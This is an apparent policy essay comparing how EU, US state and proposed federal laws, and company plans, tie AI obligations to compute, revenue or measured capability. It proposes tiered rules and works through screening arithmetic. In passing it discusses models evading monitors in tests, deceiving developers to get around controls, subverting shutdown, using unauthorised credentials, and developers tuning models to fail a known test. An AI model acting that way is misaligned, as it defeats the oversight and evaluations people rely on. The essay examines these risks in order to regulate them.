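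The federal government also has a voluntary procedure for examining frontier models before release, which Trump ordered in June. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets that order as a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. Developers don't need to pass the examination to release a model. The order that took Fable 5 offline the same month was much more forceful, but it wasn't based on a published threshold.

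A federal trigger may still emerge. An executive order signed the same day as the Accord gave officials 60 days to propose a definition of "super intelligence". If Congress or an agency later turned a definition into law, it could also affect California, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

### What the triggers have in common

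| Regime | What brings a model or company in | Who sets the capability thresholds | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Provider, with tiers required by the Code of Practice | Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Developer | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
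| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Developer | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord | The company's signature | Developer | External auditor or evaluator | None |

Compute and revenue determine whether the state laws apply. Measured capability matters afterwards, through thresholds that the developer sets and usually tests itself. EU law, by contrast, can cover a model based on capability alone, but a provider that follows the Code still sets its own tiers.

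There are good reasons to let developers do this. A legislature that fixed a pass mark in 2025 would have chosen tests that models have since mastered, and a company can update its framework much faster than a state can amend a law. The state laws also make some voluntary promises enforceable, whereas a company that ignored its framework previously risked mainly its reputation.

However, this arrangement weakens the incentive to make clear promises, because a developer that promises to halt training at a stated score can be penalised for continuing, while one that promises only to "consider" a halt faces much less risk of a penalty. The maximum penalties are also small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An auditor's criticism or bad publicity may matter more to them than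 the fine.

The EU can correct a weak threshold more directly. If a provider set its tier for cyberattacks far too high, the Commission could test the model and require stronger safeguards. The Commission's own evaluators would need to show that the model was dangerous despite the provider's results.

### A strong hacker below the compute line

A hypothetical start-up with annual revenue of $50 million trains a general-purpose model using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The model is very capable for its compute because the start-up relied heavily on a stronger model's output to train it. The model can complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and the start-up plans to publish the weights.

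In the EU, the start-up has the ordinary duties because its model was trained with well over 10²³ FLOP. It would also have to notify the Commission if the model matched the most advanced models in ability, but a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else might not meet that condition. The ordinary duties don't include testing for dangerous capabilities, so the start-up might not even know what the model can do. The Commission could designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, but it would probably learn of the danger too late, after the start-up had published the weights.

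SB 53 wouldn't apply to the start-up. If OpenAI trained the same small model, SB 53 wouldn't require a framework or published test results for it either, because those duties cover only models above the threshold. OpenAI's safety staff would still have some protection if they reported a serious danger from the model, since the whistleblower section covers smaller general-purpose models at companies that also develop frontier ones. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

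New York's law would not cover the model either, although an earlier version might have if the model had belonged to a large developer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes two ways a model could be covered under that version. The main one required more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs. The other applied to models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to reach similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the cost threshold for distilled models at $5 million. The start-up would still have been exempt, because the law applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amended law has no separate provision for distilled models.

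Illinois law would not require the start-up to have an audit, and an auditor working for a larger company would not have to examine a model this small. The Accord has no compute threshold, so a signatory that built the model would have promised to monitor its hacking ability, but the start-up hasn't signed the Accord.

With ten times as much compute, 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would be well over the EU's threshold but still under the American one. At 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the state laws would apply, but the start-up's revenue would exempt it from publishing any test results. The start-up would have to list the languages the model supports, but it would not have to disclose whether the model can break into a company's network.

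## How could obligations be tied to measured capability?

Lawmakers could tie a developer's heaviest duties to its models' test results. They have tied them to compute and revenue instead, so a start-up can train a model that breaks into company networks and not have to publish any test results. A law based on test results would have to list the dangerous capabilities, set the criteria for each tier, name someone to settle borderline cases, set dates for retesting and attach duties to each tier. These choices depend on each other. For example, a rough test may be good enough to decide whether a developer must file a report, but not whether it may sell a product worth billions of dollars.

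### Building a ladder

A short list of dangers makes it harder for officials to use a safety law for other purposes. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block models for only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he also wanted guarantees against political favouritism. But a short list leaves out some dangers, such as harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers.

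A model needs a separate tier for each danger, since a model that is good at hacking but poor at biology doesn't need biology filters. Security against theft is an exception and should match the model's highest tier, because a thief gets all of the model's abilities at once.

Lawmakers could define a tier by a test score or by expert judgement. A score is predictable, but it depends on the test harness and goes out of date. Experts can adapt to new models, but developers can't predict their decisions. As a compromise, the law could describe the ability in words, while a technical body publishes a proxy test for it and replaces that test when necessary.

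The ladder below, for cyberattacks only, is an illustration and not anyone's actual proposal.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What places a model here | Tests show neither of the abilities to the right | At least one verified success in 30 attempts to take over a simulated company network without defenders | Finds unknown flaws in well-protected software and builds working attacks without human help |
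| Who decides | Developer, with random checks | Licensed outside tester | Regulator, advised by outside testers |
| Next test | After a year or a major change | After six months or a major change | After three months or a major change |
| Reporting | Test results and serious incidents | Also risks from internal use | Also monitoring records, on request |
| Security | Normal commercial standard | Strong enough to stop criminal gangs; no publication of weights | Strong enough to stop most states |
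| Outside testing | None | Before general release | Also before internal deployment |
| Approval | None | None | Before internal deployment and general release |

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's simulated network attack, so it would probably be in Tier 1. GPT-5.5 finished it and would be in Tier 2 or higher, and GPT-6 Astra would be in Tier 3. The start-up's model would be in Tier 2 no matter how little compute went into it, so the company couldn't publish the weights.

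The number of attempts matters as much as the score. A model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, but only a 65% chance in 10. The rules would also have to set a minimum for tools and computing budget, or a developer could keep its model in Tier 1 by testing it with too little of either.

Some models will be too close to a threshold for any test to show which tier they belong in. Anthropic and METR have already had this problem with automated research, where one indicator gave a speedup of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. A simple rule is to put a model in the higher tier whenever testers can't rule that tier out. This works well for Tier 2, where the main costs are security and testing. At Tier 3, a mistake could keep a useful model off the market for months, so the regulator should have a deadline for its decision and the developer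 should have a quick way to appeal.

### A cheap screen before a full evaluation

Someone has to test the start-up's model before it can be placed in Tier 2. Thorough evaluations are too expensive to run on every model, so a regulator would probably start with a cheap screen, such as training compute or a short automated test, and fully evaluate only the models that the screen flags.

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a regulator tests all 100. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, it flags 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, it flags 9 of the other 90. Fewer than half of the 17 flagged models are then dangerous, which is a good reason for the regulator to test flagged models more closely before banning any.

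Now suppose that a screen comes first and lets 3 of the dangerous models go untested. The number found is, on average,

dangerous models × share the screen passes on × share the test catches = 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6

The table assumes that the screen also passes on 30 of the 90 harmless models.

| | Evaluate every model | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 100 | 37 |
| Dangerous models found | 8 | 5.6 |
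| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 4.4 |
| Harmless models flagged | 9 | 3 |

The screen saves 63 evaluations but more than doubles the number of dangerous models missed. A better test can't make up for this, because even a perfect one would find only the 7 dangerous models that reach it. If the screen wrongly cleared only one dangerous model, the original test would find 7.2 on average.

The figure of 5.6 also assumes that the screen and the test make unrelated mistakes. The regulator would find 7 if the three models the screen exempted included the two that the test would have missed, but only 5 if the test would have caught all three. The worse case is quite possible when compute is the screen, because a small, efficient model may have dangerous capabilities that a test would easily detect.

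A regulator could combine two screens and fully evaluate any model that either one flags. If a compute screen and a short hacking test each missed 30% of dangerous models, and their misses were independent, together they would miss 9%, and the full evaluation would find about 7.3 of the 10 dangerous models. If each screen also flagged a third of the harmless models, the regulator would have to run about 59 full evaluations instead of 37. This still seems worthwhile, although in practice the two screens would probably miss some of the same models.

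The screen's mistakes would go unnoticed unless someone tested some of the models it exempts. If the regulator fully evaluated 10 of the 63 exempt models at random, it would have about a one-in-three chance of exposing at least one of the three dangerous ones. One clean round of checks is therefore weak evidence that the screen works, but several years of checks would give a fair idea of how much it misses.

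### The bills before Congress

The most detailed American proposal bases its tiers on company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each group of companies in this table also has the duties of the groups above it.

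| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
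| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

Once the bill covers a company, the company's obligations depend partly on its models' capabilities. Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, subject to minimum requirements written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. For very large developers, the outside verifier also judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, but doesn't say how to value either. Read literally, this definition could be very permissive. If a model brought benefits of $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the definition would allow almost a 5% chance of catastrophe every year.

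The bill lets the government stop a model in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days provisionally and 90 days under a final order. The final order can be renewed only on a new finding. The order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing. Anthropic complained that it got no such explanation when the government took Fable 5 offline. But the bill defines "imminent" only as present or impending, so officials and courts would have to decide how close a danger must be.

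*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

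This is also a capability tier, and its only duty is not to build the system. The definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that people could easily modify to have such abilities, which is sensible because tests may not bring out everything a system can do. But the bill's published summary doesn't say whether the comparison is with average people or experts, how many tasks make a broad range, or what counts as "advanced AI" for the pause. Some people might argue that existing models already meet the first part of the definition. The second part is even harder to test, because nobody can safely have a system try to overthrow a government.

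In October critics obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was reportedly showing to lawmakers. thezvi describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, with stronger transparency provisions but weaker enforcement. Among the reactions thezvi collected, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI approved of the draft's rules on auditors' access to information and of employing auditors continuously. But he noted that it didn't require the government to license auditors and gave officials almost no power to write further rules. The draft therefore doesn't settle who would decide what a competent audit involves or who would update the standards as models improve.

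The draft would also make it difficult to block a model. According to Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted by thezvi, the government would have to show that no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would apparently lose their power to suspend models. Bullock partly defended the draft, arguing that a president hostile to one company could abuse broad emergency powers. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic has reason to worry about that. But the draft's protections against a mistaken order would also make a justified order harder to get.

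Any of these bills would have trouble becoming law. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as incident reporting and "kill switches". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a bipartisan kill switch bill, which would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut down their systems. That requirement would avoid most of the difficulties of placing a model in a tier, but would leave the developer to decide when to use the switch.

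### The companies' proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would carry out mandatory tests for national security dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
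- Companies would host embedded evaluators.
- A powerful new model would go through a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before developers could use it to improve later models. Safety work would be exempt.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

The last principle comes closest to a capability tier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it as a power to block models that pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety, but gives no figure for those limits. Amodei calls the whole plan an early outline.

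Regulators would also need to define what triggers the waiting period. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as saying it would apply to models with significantly higher capabilities. If "significantly" meant five points on a capability index, a company could release three models, each two points better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

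Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says the company may extend it. Even the upper figure of 90 days may not slow progress much. It is only about two weeks longer than the gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and developers could use the older model for research while they waited. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit group CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the proposals would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

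Amodei's essay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft bill, which would have overridden much of state law. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei may have changed his mind since October, but Bullock doubts it and wants to see whether Anthropic supports a bill that puts the essay into practice.

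OpenAI set out its own principles on the same day, calling for limits on how far AI can surpass people. It wants these limits even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, which OpenAI would base on perplexity and other evaluations. The first condition would be monitorability, meaning how well people and automated systems can tell what a model is doing.

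Monitorability is a good place to start because developers need to see what a model is doing to investigate its behaviour or stop it in time, and OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Testers can also measure it, for example by telling a model to evade monitors and counting how often the monitors catch it. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, so a monitorability condition might already have caused OpenAI difficulty. The proposal doesn't specify what detection rate would be enough, where the first threshold lies or who would decide whether a developer had met the condition.

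Pachocki had described a more specific version eight days earlier. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wanted shared norms for evaluating models near the limit and for attacking their safety cases. A milestone fixed in advance is harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure than "sufficient safeguards". But he didn't propose a figure for the limit, and developers might disagree about whether a new monitor was good enough to count.

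Both OpenAI proposals depend on agreement among companies. OpenAI says it paused training in September without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. A shared rule would reduce what a company loses by being cautious, but only if someone could detect and punish violations. Under Amodei's plan, public authorities would enforce the rule, while OpenAI hasn't said who would.

### Getting developers to test properly

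If a test result determines a company's obligations, the company benefits from testing its model poorly. It could use a weak harness or stop after a few attempts, which would put its model in a lower tier. thezvi worries that developers could game risk reports in a similar way, and says Anthropic has already written a safety framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

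Regulators can discourage poor testing by putting any model in the higher tier until its tests meet a published standard for eliciting capabilities. They could also require a new evaluation whenever an outsider elicits much more capability than the developer reported, and penalize the developer if it ignored an obvious method.

Outside testers also need incentives to be strict. Bullock fears that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves not to have been safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The developer still hires its own verifier, though, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator assign verifiers to companies would remove that reason.

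Even honest companies may train towards a test that matters so much to them. If the rules named one simulated network, a developer could teach its model to fail on that network and leave its hacking skill otherwise intact. The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret and replace them often. OpenAI did something similar with the exploit test it rebuilt for Astra. Replacing tasks, however, makes scores from different years harder to compare.

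Secret and changing tests also make the law less predictable. A company knows its planned compute before it spends billions on a training run, but it can't know what the model will be able to do. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing practice tasks similar in kind and difficulty to the secret ones, and developers could prepare to meet the obligations one tier above their last model's. Some uncertainty would remain, as it does for drug companies, which pay for trials without knowing whether regulators will approve the drug.

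Companies don't have much certainty now, either. According to Observer (2026), the improvised handling of the Mythos and Fable suspensions persuaded Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the US needed a permanent standards body. He proposed one based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Reviews would be voluntary at first and become a condition of selling models once the process had been shown to work.

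Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, object to regulating AI model by model. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so an approval scheme could let companies continue dangerously with official approval. They are right that passing a test can't prove a model safe. A tiered system can still require stronger protections against the dangers that tests reveal, as long as regulators don't treat a low tier as proof of safety.

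The argument is much harder to answer if the danger could appear suddenly during training, before anyone had tested the model. Only a limit that applies beforehand would help then, such as a pause on all training above a certain amount of compute, but that would also stop many harmless models. A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem as testing, because someone would still have to recognise when a system is about to qualify.

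### Models that change after release

A model's capabilities can rise above its tier when people build better tools for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to reassess a model after a substantial modification, such as offering a new way to fine-tune it, adding a feature or releasing its weights. These are all changes by the developer, and the bill's definition doesn't clearly cover a better scaffold built by someone else, even though a scaffold such as Project Naptime can raise a model's score many times over.

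A tiered system needs to retest models at fixed intervals and whenever someone shows that a model has an ability from a higher tier. A regulator could pay rewards for such demonstrations, as software companies do for reports of security flaws. After a demonstration, the developer would have a short period to add the higher tier's safeguards, but would have to restrict the model immediately if the danger was urgent.

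Retests can't do this for published weights, so testers would have to allow for future improvements before a developer published the weights. For this reason, the illustrative ladder bars publication at Tier 2 and above. The ban would deprive researchers and small companies of some useful models, and it would protect the public much less if developers elsewhere published equally capable ones.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that, unless someone intervenes, open models on ordinary consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today. If so, restrictions in a few countries would mainly delay these risks. A delay of several months can still help when defenders use a restricted model to find and fix software flaws in the meantime. It helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better surveillance take much longer to develop than software patches.

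### Who carries the burden

TheBlaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of rules and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this by exempting smaller companies from most duties. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said that tying coverage to large investments in AI spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. However, the same exemption would also apply to a small company with a dangerous model.

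A capability ladder would be fairer in one respect, because a small company with a harmless model would have only light duties. But heavy duties would still fall on a small company with a strong model. If a full evaluation cost $2 million, about as much as the biology trial, it would take 4% of annual revenue from a company earning $50 million and 0.04% from one earning $5 billion. The government could test small companies' models for free, which would also encourage them to come forward.

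The government would need staff to tie obligations to measured capability. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would run it. The essay also points out that the Under Secretary can raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, the government would need a new law to cover smaller models that are equally dangerous.

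The think tank FAI defends the bill's reliance on licensed private verifiers, who would supply the expertise while the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria and stepped in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This helps less if the experts already work elsewhere. Hatheway (2026) says in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

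The number of staff needed may be manageable, though. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. If each full evaluation took as much work, the 37 in the screening example would require about 20 people working full-time for a year, and testing all 100 models would require about 53. These estimates are rough because METR was assessing a company's research speed, not a model's hacking skill. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of posts. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building government capacity now while avoiding overregulation in the short term, so that officials would be ready if stricter rules became necessary.

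Some people worry more about a well-staffed regulator than a weak one. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, thinks a licensing system would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology, and doubts that any single body could deal with all of AI's risks. Allowing the regulator to block models only for a few named dangers addresses part of this concern. So does making its orders temporary and requiring it to give reasons for them, as in the FRONTIER Act.

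Another approach puts less weight on the model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should address the whole chain of risk in a particular use and strengthen whatever limits the harm. For biological weapons, that could mean checking who buys synthetic DNA, which helps regardless of which model a criminal has used. This approach helps less against an AI agent that attacks a company while the agent is still being trained. Laws could combine these controls with capability tiers, and relax some of a tier's duties where the controls are strong.

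### Should a tier depend on propensity?

A law based only on capability would have treated GPT-6.1 Astra much like its predecessor, even though OpenAI withheld the new model because of its conduct. A model that breaks rules can do more damage than an equally capable one that follows them, so there is a good case for taking propensity into account.

Some of the bills already do this in part. Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them to get around controls. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. That would make the Hugging Face break-in easier to classify than it is under California's law, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Sanders and Casar include subverting shutdown commands among the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal their agency would require. Any model that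 can operate a computer may be able to subvert those commands, so in practice the agency would have to test whether the model tends to do so.

A sensible rule would let propensity raise a model's tier but never lower it. Lowering the tier for good behaviour would be risky, because the model might only have recognised the tests, and someone who stole the weights could train the good behaviour away. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, once people have checked that it was real. Developers would still have a reason to train well-behaved models, because good behaviour would keep a model from being moved to a higher tier and could help a model already in that tier get approved.

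To enforce such an obligation, a regulator would need to define the behaviour it covers without relying on guesses about a model's motives. "Scheming" would be hard to prove in court, but an investigator can check the logs to see whether a model used a credential that the user had not authorised. The regulator could then set a maximum rate for that behaviour in real use, since rates from staged scenarios depend so much on who designs them.

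Suppose the limit were one unauthorised access in 100,000 sessions. A developer would need about 300,000 independent sessions without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its model was below the limit, or about 474,000 with one incident. A company whose staff ran 10,000 sessions a day could collect that evidence in 30 to 48 days of internal use. If its monitoring caught only half the incidents, it would need twice as many sessions.

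If finding incidents moves a company to a higher tier, the company has a reason not to look for them. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for hiding incidents or deleting logs, and an honest report should lead to repairs and closer monitoring before any harsher response. Embedded evaluators could compare the company's incident count with the original records. They could also plant known violations in the logs to measure how many the monitoring misses, and the regulator could adjust the reported incident rate for those misses.
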